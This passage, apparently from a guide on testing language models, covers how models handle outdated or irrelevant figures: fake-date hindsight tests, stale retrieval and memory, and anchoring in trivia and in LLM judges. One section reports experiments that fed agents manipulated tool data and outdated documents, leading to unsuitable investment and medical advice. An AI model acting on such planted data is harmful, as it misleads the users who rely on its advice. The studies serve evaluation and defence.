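The flip rate in the corrected arm is 21 out of 63, or 33 per cent. Its 95 per cent interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count, is 23 to 46 per cent. A user who asks once has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting the warranted advice, and sees no sign that another run might have produced the opposite advice.

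With the old price visible, the mean falls from $240 to $227. In nine runs, the model still compared its estimate with $100, valued the share at about $150 and advised buying. These low valuations offset some of the excess in the other runs, so the mean moves closer to the warranted $179 even though the nine answers rely on the stale value. Comparing the means would miss this, because the 95 per cent interval for the $13 fall runs from a fall of $30 to a rise of $4. The calculation that gave 63 runs assumed a standard deviation of $12, but two clusters $90 apart raise it to about $46.

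The street number raised the mean by $3, with an interval from −$1 to $7. This rules out a large effect from the number 180 alone, though an effect of $6 remains possible. The much larger change in the corrected arm must depend on the model reading 180 as a price.

Suppose the averages for the seven rewordings ranged from $141 to $163, a spread of $22. With nine runs each, chance alone would produce a spread of about $11, so the wording probably had some effect. The $120 rise in the larger cluster is far larger than the $22 spread. If the correction had raised the estimate by only $10, the change would have been clearly detectable against the baseline but no bigger than the effect of rewording the question. A tester should report how the change compares with both the baseline and the rewordings.

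Making several comparisons also raises the risk of a false alarm. Four comparisons, each with a 5 per cent risk, have a combined risk of up to 20 per cent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons.

### Finding jumps and finding the input that matters most

Testing only two prices can't show how the model's estimate changes between them. Adding $120, $140 and $160, each tested in fresh sessions, shows the change in smaller steps. The table shows how three hypothetical models would respond.

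| Price | Weight of 0.3 on price | Always 50% above price | Keeps $150 until the price passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| $120 | $158 | $180 | $150 |
| $140 | $166 | $210 | $150 |
| $160 | $173 | $240 | $240 |
| $180 | $179 | $270 | $270 |

The last two models give the same answers at $100 and $180 but differ in between. One has an elasticity of 1 throughout. The other has an elasticity of 0 up to $140 and 3.5 between $140 and $160, which suggests that it values the company independently of the market price and abandons that value as soon as the market price exceeds it.

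A ladder tests one input. To find out which input the answer depends on most, the tester can raise each input by 10 per cent in turn, returning it to its original value before changing the next. Suppose the prompt asks the model to value a share using only next year's payment (C) of $5, a required return (r) of 8 per cent and permanent growth (g) of 5 per cent. The prompt also mentions a share price of $100 and states that the payment stays at $5 if growth changes. The warranted changes come from the formula C / (r − g), and the model's changes are invented for illustration.

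| Input raised by 10% | New value | Warranted change in estimate | Model's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $5.50 | +10% | +2% |
| Required return | 8.8% | −21% | −4% |
| Growth | 5.5% | +20% | +5% |
| Share price | $110 | 0% | +10% |

This model's estimate depends mainly on the price, which the prompt told it not to use, and too little on the other three inputs. Small entries need caution because a 4 per cent change on an estimate of $150 is $6, the smallest shift that can be reliably detected with 63 runs.

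A one-at-a-time table misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. The separate warranted changes for the required return and growth add up to about −1 per cent, but raising both together lowers the value by 9 per cent, because the gap between them widens from 3 points to 3.3. A model can also have interactions of its own, such as relying on the price only when the prompt gives no growth rate. To check a suspected pair, the tester needs four prompts: one with neither change, one with each change alone and one with both.

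### Where the method comes from

Software engineers have used similar comparisons for decades. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addressed programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route through a large network. If every road runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination should give the same distance. A different distance reveals a fault even when nobody knows the correct distance. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a single rule like this can check any number of test cases.

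*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such rules for language tasks. Most require the answer to stay the same after a harmless edit, as in the reworded arm, and some require it to change. The researchers applied 36 of the rules to three older models in about 560,000 tests, and the models broke the rules 18 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers checked 937 of these failures by hand, only about 60 per cent were real faults. The others often occurred because the edit had changed the meaning or the rule didn't suit the example. A tester should therefore read a sample of the answers before blaming the model.

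Contrast sets mostly use edits that should change the answer. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to existing test questions, such as turning "two" dogs into "three" in a description of a pair of photographs. Models scored up to 25 per cent lower on the edited questions. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a set correctly. By that standard, a model would have to respond correctly to the new price and ignore the street number. Gardner and colleagues note that such sets can reveal failures but can't confirm that a model succeeds, because they cover only a few of the possible edits.

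### The fake date tests

Researchers often judge a model by asking it to "forecast" past events and telling it to ignore everything it knows about later ones. To test whether models follow that instruction, two economists at the Bank of Russia used this kind of comparison on economic forecasts. They kept the economic statistics in the prompt the same and changed the date (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026, *Fake Date Tests*).

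The economists gave a model the lower bound of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate, economic growth and inflation, and asked it to forecast one of them a year ahead. They told it not to use any other knowledge of events from three years before the forecast date onward. One version of the prompt gave the real date of the statistics, and the other gave a false date, 15 February 2030. They did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 runs per version at a temperature of 0.7. They tested three open models from 2025, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1.

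They compared whole distributions of forecasts, so the test could detect clusters as well as a shift in the average. For each date they pooled the 200 forecasts, shuffled the "real" and "fake" labels 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed at least as much as the original ones. All three models showed significant differences between the real and fake groups for all three quantities, even after a Bonferroni correction for the 80 dates.

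The gaps were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008 the interest rate was 1 per cent, growth 0.8 per cent and inflation 3.7 per cent. In the sample answers that Eliseev and Seleznev print, the models forecast rates of 0, 0.5 and 0 per cent when given the real date, and 2.5, 3 and 2.5 per cent when given the fake one. The Federal Reserve cut the lower bound to zero that December.

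If you know it is November 2008, you normally have an excellent reason to expect a rate cut. The date should have had no effect here only because the prompt ruled out using that knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations often showed no sign of hindsight. Given the real date, it argued plausibly that weak growth was a greater concern than high inflation, but it argued the opposite when the same statistics were dated 2030.

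One weakness of the test is that a model might respond to a date for reasons unrelated to hindsight. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by moving the date around within the future, up to 2035, where hindsight is impossible. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates, although for the February 2025 statistics some of Qwen3's changes were about as large. Some of Qwen3's growth forecasts also varied with the season. The fake date was always in February, so for most of the real dates the test had changed the month as well as the year. When they repeated Qwen3's growth comparison with matching months, a significant difference remained.

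## Checking that the model uses the current figure

In the invented results for the share, nine of 63 runs still compared the estimate with $100, even though the prompt gave the new price and said the old one was wrong. The tester knew where the $100 came from, but in ordinary use an old figure can come from the model's training, a search result, notes saved from earlier sessions, a tool such as a price feed, or an earlier message in the conversation. It helps to know which, because a fix for one source can make another worse. For example, turning on search helps a model that is relying on its training, but it can also bring in an outdated page.

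### What models remember from training

When a prompt leaves out a figure and the model doesn't look it up, the figure has to come from training. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how well older models recall the annual revenue of companies listed in the United States. They wrote 197,011 questions covering 1980 to 2022 and accepted any answer within 10 per cent of the true figure. Llama-3-70B was right for 54 per cent of companies when asked about 2017 revenue, but only 6 per cent when asked about 1995. All four models that answered the full set also did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020.

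With a 10 per cent allowance, the check probably misses some outdated values. If a company's revenue grows by 5 per cent a year, last year's figure is within 10 per cent of this year's.

A company's large size doesn't guarantee a correct figure either. For Llama-3-70B, a tenfold increase in market value multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 and the odds of a wrong one by about 1.2, because the model gave a number more often for larger companies.

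Models also recall some economic statistics well and others badly. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, for quarterly US data without letting it search. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for economic growth and 2.6 for growth in industrial production. Over the year before the model's cutoff in April 2024, the errors for most of these series roughly doubled. One likely reason is that books and academic papers about a period appear months or years later, so the training text contains less about the most recent events.

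Statistical agencies also revise their figures, and the model blended the versions. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised growth rate, the model's answers behaved like an average with 59 per cent of the weight on the revised figure and 41 per cent on the one first published. If the first figure were 2 per cent and the revised one 3 per cent, such an average would be about 2.6 per cent, which matches neither. When they asked for the first figure instead, the revised one still got about a third of the weight.

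Telling a model to use the latest data may not help much. In another test, the model had to name the most recent release available on a given day, and it often named an outdated one. The researchers then told it to choose the newer release if it was at least 51 per cent sure that release was out. Accuracy improved for construction spending but fell for inflation, because the model now named releases that had not yet appeared.

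Newer models also have trouble with recent changes. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested 12 models on medical advice that had reversed. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on all the reversals that were several years old, but on only 87 per cent of the recent ones. For the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 97 to 61 per cent. The two sets contained different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder.

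### When the old figure stays in view

Putting the right figure in the prompt helps only if the model uses it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an old value remains beside the new one. Each prompt contained four numbered statements and an instruction that, if two were about the same fact, the higher-numbered one replaced the other. In one version, the current statement appeared with three unrelated ones. In the other, the old statement took the place of one of the unrelated statements.

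Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, each answered all 74 questions correctly when the old statement was absent. When it was present, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 65, and every wrong answer was the old value.

The facts were synthetic, and the replacements often contradicted the real world. One "old" statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "current" one replaced him with Thomas Kyd. The models' training therefore favoured many of the old answers. The effect might be smaller for a share price, where neither figure looks more familiar.

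*When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) used wording closer to what a user would write when correcting a chatbot. Its 130 questions were about software values that had changed, such as settings. Given only the current value, a small open model was right 95.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt said that the value "was A; is now B", accuracy fell to 84.6 per cent, and the share of answers giving only the old value rose from 0.8 to 14.6 per cent. An even smaller model from the same family marked the answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the old value clearly still caused errors when the prompt plainly stated the correction.

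Search can bring both the old and the current value into the prompt without anyone noticing. For *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) collected 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's team, and used 468 of them for the final tests. A common type of search ranks statements by how similar their meaning is to the question. A question about Sagan's current team matches statements about his old and new teams roughly equally well, because both name Sagan. This type of search put an outdated value first 53 per cent of the time.

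Sorting the best matches by date raised the share of searches that returned the current value first from 46 to 93 per cent, but the old statements remained further down the list. When Qwen2.5-14B answered from these results without seeing the dates, its accuracy fell from 56 to 33 per cent. A developer who checked only the top search result would have seen the improvement and missed the drop in accuracy.

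Murshed then compared a search that kept old versions of the fact below the first result with one that removed them. Both searches put the same statement first for every question, and that statement was the current one 99 per cent of the time. The table shows this comparison alongside the other two experiments.

| Study | Model | What marks the newer value | Right without old value | Right with old value |
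|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poikarayil and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Higher statement number | 100% | 44.6% |
| Poikarayil and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Higher statement number | 100% | 87.8% |
| Yadav | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | "was A; is now B" | 95.4% | 84.6% |
| Murshed | Qwen2.5-14B | Nothing | 98.3% | 32.7% |
| Murshed | GLM-4.6 | Nothing | 97.9% | 68.4% |
| Murshed | Qwen2.5-14B | Year on each statement | 98.3% | 98.3% |
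| Murshed | GLM-4.6 | Year on each statement | 97.2% | 95.7% |

The 32.7 per cent result is the easiest in the table to excuse, even though it looks the worst. The prompt didn't indicate which statement was newer, so the model had no sound way to choose. When each statement included a year, the problem almost disappeared. The results with numbered statements and with "was A; is now B" are more worrying, because those prompts did contain the information the models needed.

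All these experiments used short lists of facts and mostly small models, so they don't show how often a leading model would reuse an old price in a long chat. The previous section's test arm with the old price visible measures that directly for the model being tested.

### An old figure that comes back

Some assistants save notes between sessions, and an outdated figure in those notes can be treated as current again by mistake. Yadav tested a memory system that retires an old value when a new one arrives. After the system stored the 130 old statements and then the 130 new ones, 98.5 per cent of its answers were correct. When it received the old statements again, as might happen if an assistant reopened an old file, accuracy fell to 10.8 per cent because the system treated each repeated statement as an update.

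A rule that a retired value can never return raised accuracy to 97.7 per cent, but it would fail whenever a value really did change back. Yadav points out that no system can distinguish a real change back from a repeat of old data if it sees only the values and the order in which they arrived. If an assistant's notes on the share contain $100, then $180, then $100 again, either the price fell or somebody reopened last month's report. Only the date to which each price applies can show which happened, and the time when the assistant read the price cannot replace it.

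A memory system may also mark a value as out of date but still retrieve it as if it were current. In tests on 150 facts, Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system that developers can add to an assistant, had correctly marked most superseded statements as invalid, but its default search didn't use those marks. The language model Qwen2.5-14B answered 59 per cent of questions correctly from the default results and 89 per cent when valid statements came first. A claim that a product keeps its memory up to date therefore needs testing with the settings the product actually uses.

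### When one document is out of date

A search may also return a single old document and nothing newer. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. For example, routine vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures was once standard medical advice. The researchers first asked the model each question without a document and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then added a document supporting the old answer and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

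On the medical questions, one outdated document overturned 30 per cent of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37 per cent from Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt included the document's year but no instruction to trust it. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66 and 75 per cent. With that instruction, rates across four open models and all four subjects ranged from 17 per cent in software to 91 per cent in medicine.

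Those higher rates partly reflect the models following the prompt's instructions. But developers do write such instructions to make search useful, even though the instructions also make an outdated result more harmful. When the document was current, the open models followed it in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, and it corrected nearly all the answers they had previously got wrong.

A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

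Dates did little to help here, although they nearly solved the problem in StaleBench. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals and showed models the same old document twice, dating the question once while the advice still applied and once after it had lapsed. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in 47.

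The two studies are compatible, because in StaleBench the model had both values and only needed to pick the one with the later year. A single document dated 2015 doesn't show whether its advice is still current. For a share price, the date alone is usually enough, because prices change daily. For a tax rate or a medical limit, the prompt should specify whether the figure is still in force.

### When a tool returns the wrong figure

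A price feed or risk database looks more authoritative than a web page, and a model may accept its output without question. *Sell Me This Stock* (2026) tested this with eight models that gave investment advice in 23-turn conversations, running each conversation once with correct tool data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, the models recommended shares that were too risky for the client in 65 to 99 per cent of turns. When they cited a risk score, they repeated the exact wrong value in 80 per cent of cases, and no model objected in any of the 1,840 turns.

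The clients' messages came from real advisory dialogues, but the tool data were synthetic. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, describes the design in more detail. The study used ten users and ten well-known US shares, each with a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). At every turn, the model recommended three to five shares. The manipulation included false risk scores and slanted headlines.

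The 65 to 99 per cent range makes the effect of the wrong data look larger than it was. In the earlier version, which covered seven models, 46 to 78 per cent of turns were already unsuitable with correct data, compared with 65 to 93 per cent after the manipulation. A turn counted as unsuitable if it included even one share above the client's risk limit, which happened easily because there were so few shares to choose from. The manipulation still did harm, because a score weighted by the severity of each mismatch got worse for all seven models.

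The usual quality score hardly reflected this. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.744 with correct data to 0.723 with manipulated data. The score measures how well the recommended shares match a ranking by general usefulness, not whether they suit the client. When Wu and colleagues subtracted points for unsuitable shares, the drop was larger, from 0.467 to 0.290. A company that monitored only the first score would have seen almost nothing wrong.

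These figures were deliberately false and more extreme than most outdated prices would be. The experiment is still relevant to stale data because the models had no independent figure to compare with the tool's output. Asking them to check their own advice failed because the check relied on the same wrong data. In one experiment, a leading model used its own knowledge to flag the manipulation in 99 to 100 per cent of turns, but its recommendations were no more suitable overall. A tester should therefore look at the final advice, even if the model has correctly identified a problem with the data.

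Checking the numbers alone would also miss some errors. Wu and colleagues found that slanted headlines changed Claude's recommendations when every number was correct.

### When the figure changes but the decision doesn't

A figure can be correct when the model gives its advice and wrong by the time somebody acts on it. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives an invented example. At 13:05, an assistant makes a sound choice of restaurant in the Bellhaven district for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces that work at the Gorran substation will cut the power from 19:50. The announcement doesn't mention the restaurant, but the substation supplies Bellhaven, so the restaurant will have no power at dinner time.

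Merimi and colleagues separate six times: when someone wrote the evidence, when the assistant last verified it, when it decided, the last moment to change the decision, when the user acts and when the result is known. Better search shortens only the gap between verifying the evidence and deciding. If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the chance that it still holds after a time t is

P = e^(−λt)

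Suppose a jam seller's supplier changes its prices once every 100 days on average, and the seller sends a price offer 30 days after the model recommended it. Even if the unit cost was correct on the day of the recommendation, the chance that it is still correct is e^(−0.3), or 74 per cent. To be more certain, the seller has to check the cost again before sending the offer.

The paper tested five models, from the small Ministral 8B to GPT-6.1 Sol, on fictional decisions with two options. When the models received no later news, they kept every original choice, so their accuracy equalled the share of decisions that should have stood. That follows almost automatically from the design. The more informative result is that the models changed their decision in 91 to 100 per cent of cases when they received decisive news. Most failures to update happened because the news never reached the model.

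The chance of ending with the right decision is roughly

A = (1 − π)K + πρS

where π is the share of decisions that should change, K is the chance that the model keeps a sound decision, ρ is the chance that decisive news reaches a decision that should change, and S is the chance that the model then switches. In one set of 128 decisions, half should have changed. A search that compared each news item with the text of the decision delivered 62 per cent of the decisive items. A model that handled everything perfectly would have scored 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.62, or 81 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79 per cent. Qwen3-235B received the same news and scored only 60 per cent, largely because it also abandoned decisions that should have stood.

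These errors often involved timing. Even when Merimi and colleagues gave the models only related news, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B dropped every plan where the disruption would end before the activity began, while Claude kept them all. A test of whether a model updates its decisions should therefore include news that shouldn't change the decision.

When each decision was made, the researchers had a model list three to eight events that would stop the plan from working. The search then compared news with these conditions as well, and 92 per cent of the decisive items reached the right decision. For the invented share, a useful condition would be "the price rises above $150". A correction to $180 should then prompt a review of the advice, even if it arrives in another document a week later.

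### Tracing a figure through an answer

Anyone about to rely on a recommendation can use the steps below to check it for outdated figures. The steps apply to facts that have a source. A figure that a user suggests without evidence needs a different test.

1. **Ask for the value, date and source of each important figure.** The date should be when the price or cost applied. A page that the model opened this morning may contain last month's price.
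2. **Open the source.** If the model names none, treat the figure as a memory from training. If the figure appears in no published source, it may be a blend of several versions. A second answer from the same model doesn't count as confirmation, because it may use the same data.
3. **Search the answer for the old value.** This is easier in a test with distinctive prices, such as $101.37 and $183.64. Read each match, since "the price is no longer $101.37" is harmless.
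4. **Recalculate every figure that depends on the correction.** An old price can survive in a ratio or a quantity even when the price itself no longer appears.
5. **Check the recommendation and anything already prepared from it,** such as an order, a spreadsheet or an email to a customer.

Listing the dependent figures before looking at the new answer helps with the fourth step. Suppose the invented company earns $5 a share and pays a $2 dividend, and the user has $9,000 to invest. With a weight of 0.3 on the market price, the list would be as follows.

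| Figure | Price of $100 | Price of $180 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share | $5 | $5 |
| Price-to-earnings ratio | 20 | 36 |
| Dividend yield | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Estimated value | $150 | $179 |
| Gap between estimate and price | +50% | −1% |
| Shares that $9,000 buys | 90 | 50 |
| Advice | Buy | Hold |

Working backwards from the new answer often reveals a leftover figure. If the answer gives a price of $180 and a price-to-earnings ratio of 20, the company would have to earn $9 a share. It earns $5, so the ratio still uses the old price. If an answer tells the user to buy 90 shares, they would cost $16,200, nearly twice the budget.

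If the model uses an outdated figure, the tester can find its source by repeating the question in a new session with search, memory and tools switched off, then turning them on one at a time. A developer can also read the log of everything that entered the prompt. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend recording whether the prompt contained the new value, the old value or both, and which one the model used. If the new value was missing, the problem is in the search or memory system. If both were there and the model used the old one, dating the values more clearly or removing the old one from the prompt may help.

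This check finds only figures that the model failed to update. The model that raised its estimate from $150 to $270 would pass most of it. Its answer used the new price throughout, and the price-to-earnings ratio, dividend yield and number of shares could all be correct. Only the estimate and the advice based on it would be wrong, because the new price influenced them too much.

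## Measuring the pull of a number that should not matter

A share's price is partly relevant to its value, so it is hard to say how much of the price's influence on the $270 valuation was an error. Psychologists avoid this problem by using an obviously random number.

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Later experiments found similar effects. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had people compare each of thirteen objects with its own random number before estimating anything, and each number still influenced the estimate for its object.

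Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) proposed an anchoring index to measure the size of the pull:

anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. A negative index means the higher anchor produced the lower estimate. The index does not measure accuracy, since median estimates of 75 and 95 per cent would also have given 0.36.

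The ordinary index can hide a large effect when the anchors are far apart. Suppose a model prices the second-hand bicycle at $50 when it is in locker 10 and at $200 when it is in locker 10,000. The price has quadrupled, but the index is only 150 / 9,990, or 0.015. A logarithmic version compares ratios instead:

log index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

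This gives ln(4) / ln(1,000), or 0.20. If the model answers in cents instead of dollars, the log index stays the same, but the ordinary index rises a hundredfold because the answers are multiplied by 100 and the locker numbers are not. The log index is the elasticity from earlier with the anchor as the input, and its warranted value is 0 when the anchor is irrelevant.

### Trivia questions with an anchor

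*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) adapts these experiments for language models. Its dataset, SynAnchors, includes 60 questions in the style of the wheel experiment. The model first answers whether, for example, the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then estimates the number. Another 40 questions each follow an unrelated remark, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

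The researchers ran each higher-or-lower question 100 times with each anchor, and each stray-number question 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. They counted a higher-or-lower question as anchored if the difference between the answers was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. For a stray-number question, the difference had to be statistically significant and average more than 20 per cent.

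| Model | Average index, higher-or-lower questions | Higher-or-lower questions anchored | Stray-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

Human studies usually find an index of about 0.4 to 0.6, so by this measure the better models were less anchored than people. The models' averages probably overstate the effect, because Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of each question's index, so chance differences in opposite directions added up instead of cancelling out. Their measure for stray numbers has a similar problem, because it compares pairs of runs, and even two runs of an identical prompt differ. If a model's answers normally vary with a standard deviation of 18 per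 cent, pairs of runs will differ by about 20 per cent without any anchor. The significance test offers some protection, but a small model with erratic answers can still look more anchored than it is.

It is also debatable whether the figure of 2,500 fjords is irrelevant. The model didn't see it come from a wheel, and people who ask whether something is above or below a number have usually chosen a sensible one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this by giving models the same numbers with two different origins.

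The anchoring part of Jhang's study used 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high anchor was the true answer multiplied by 1.5, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. Each anchor appeared in two prompts. In one, Jhang told the model that an unrelated random-number generator had produced the number and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. In the other, Jhang attributed the number to a "reliable reference source". A fifth prompt contained no anchor. Jhang ran every prompt in a fresh session without search and published the plan before collecting the main data.

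Random numbers shifted the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only slightly. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, nearly copied them, even though the prompt described them as random. Its log index was about 0.95. Since the high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, this means that Qwen3's estimates after the high anchor were on average about 2.15 times those after the low one.

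A random number would rarely be so close to the truth, so a model with some information about the subject might be right to give the label less weight. But that would hardly justify following the number almost completely.

Jhang also tested whether asking for several estimates weakens the pull. The model gave five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right, and the software calculated their weighted average. In an example from another part of the study, GPT-6.1 Sol was asked for the chance that a keen hiker was both a lorry driver and a member of a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2 per cent. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which average 1.925 per cent.

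For Qwen3, this request lowered the index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34, so estimates were about 32 per cent higher with the high anchor than with the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model that does reason, the index rose from 0.04 to 0.20, and the gap between its estimates grew from about 3 to 17 per cent. These averages are descriptive and not among the results that Jhang's planned tests confirmed, but they give little reason to adopt the format for every model.

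Jhang planned 45 tests, covering anchoring and several other biases. Only one showed a change clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as important. In that test, gpt-oss-120b read that an event had happened and then had to say how likely it was. Asking for five estimates increased its error by almost 11 percentage points.

In a follow-up experiment, four models answered probability problems with exact answers. Their average error was 5.1 points when they gave one estimate and 0.8 points when they set out the arithmetic first. It was 7.8 points when they gave several estimates and 10.5 when they also gave weights. For the same response, using a weighted or an unweighted average made almost no difference, so the increase in error came from what the prompt requested, not from the averaging.

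### Whether larger models resist anchors

In SynAnchors, GPT-4o was less anchored than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the two reasoning models did best on the higher-or-lower questions. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also linked reasoning to weaker anchoring, using simulated price negotiations in which a model playing the seller deliberately used an anchor.

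By contrast, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found persistent anchoring in the stronger GPT models. Step-by-step reasoning and instructions to ignore the anchor did not remove it. A smaller test, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, had five models set a price, with 20 runs after a low anchor and 20 after a high one. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 0.13, and the newer GPT-4.5 had 0.06. The other three models gave the same answer in every run, which could mean that they resisted the anchor or that the scenario had an obvious answer.

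Researchers could find support for almost any position by varying how they test for anchoring. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment with different models, instructions, questions, distances between anchors and rules for extreme answers. The anchoring indices ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different developers that all show human-like anchoring, and the result would look robust even though most other versions gave different results.

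Much of the dispute may arise because models have learned the answers to some questions and not others. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120b on both kinds. On general knowledge, the median index was exactly 0, because the model gave the answer it had learned. On quantities for invented commodities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model's answer was roughly the anchor. Stating in the prompt that the experiment was about anchoring bias did not reduce the effect. In 3 to 4 per cent of the cases with invented commodities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

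The same model therefore looks either immune or completely anchored, depending on the question. Bose argues that following the anchor may be rational when it is the only information available. The weighting formula used earlier for share prices shows why. If the model's own estimate has a typical error of k and the number in the prompt has a typical error of a, both measured in logarithms, the best weight on the number is

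w = k² / (k² + a²)

This assumes the two errors are independent. The table applies the formula to a number that is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a is about 0.4.

| What the model knows | Typical error factor of its own estimate | Weight on the number (w) |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised fact | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| A good rough idea | 1.2 | 0.17 |
| As much as the number itself conveys | 1.5 | 0.50 |
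| Almost nothing | 3.3 | 0.90 |

A model that followed this one rule would have an index of 0 on memorised facts and 0.90 on questions it knew almost nothing about. A larger model has memorised more facts, so its average index on trivia is lower even if it treats numbers the same way when it doesn't know the answer. Jhang ran into this problem with questions that Huang and colleagues had chosen a year earlier to be unfamiliar to models. A preliminary check for known answers flagged GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Jhang dropped the planned anchoring tests for them.

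A small anchoring index on trivia questions is weak evidence of how a model will handle a valuation, a selling price or a budget, where it has no answer to remember. Bose suggests testing questions on which the model has varying amounts of knowledge. People typically rely partly on what they know and partly on the anchor, but Bose's experiment tested only the two extremes of knowledge.

A random number has no relation to the answer, so its weight in the formula should be 0 in every row of the table, however little the model knows. Qwen3's index of 0.95 is therefore a fault, though the same index might not be one if the number were the only figure supplied about an invented commodity.

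### Earlier scores and stated error counts

Companies often use one model to grade the output of another, and the prompt may include the score from an earlier round. A model can't recall the right grade from memory, so grading is closer to a valuation than trivia is. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts included summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers. One prompt gave no history, another described the text as a revision, and a third added an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality, but the prompt presented it as genuine.

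They attempted 192,000 gradings. Compared with the prompt without history, the third prompt lowered the average score for seven of the eight models by more than the choice of texts could easily explain. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Many texts were near the pass mark, so the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

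Larger models were not consistently less affected. Scores from the Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) fell by 0.25 points, compared with 0.01 for the 8-billion version and 0.03 for the 70-billion version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models in the test, had the largest fall.

GPT-4.1 gave one story an average score of 5.0 with no history and 4.4 with an earlier score, and the second average was nearly the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. An anchoring index that compared only those two anchors would be close to 0 and would not show the drop of more than half a point. For one of the summaries, the score rose with the anchor, by about 0.27 points for each extra point. A test therefore needs a version with no number as well as a high and a low anchor.

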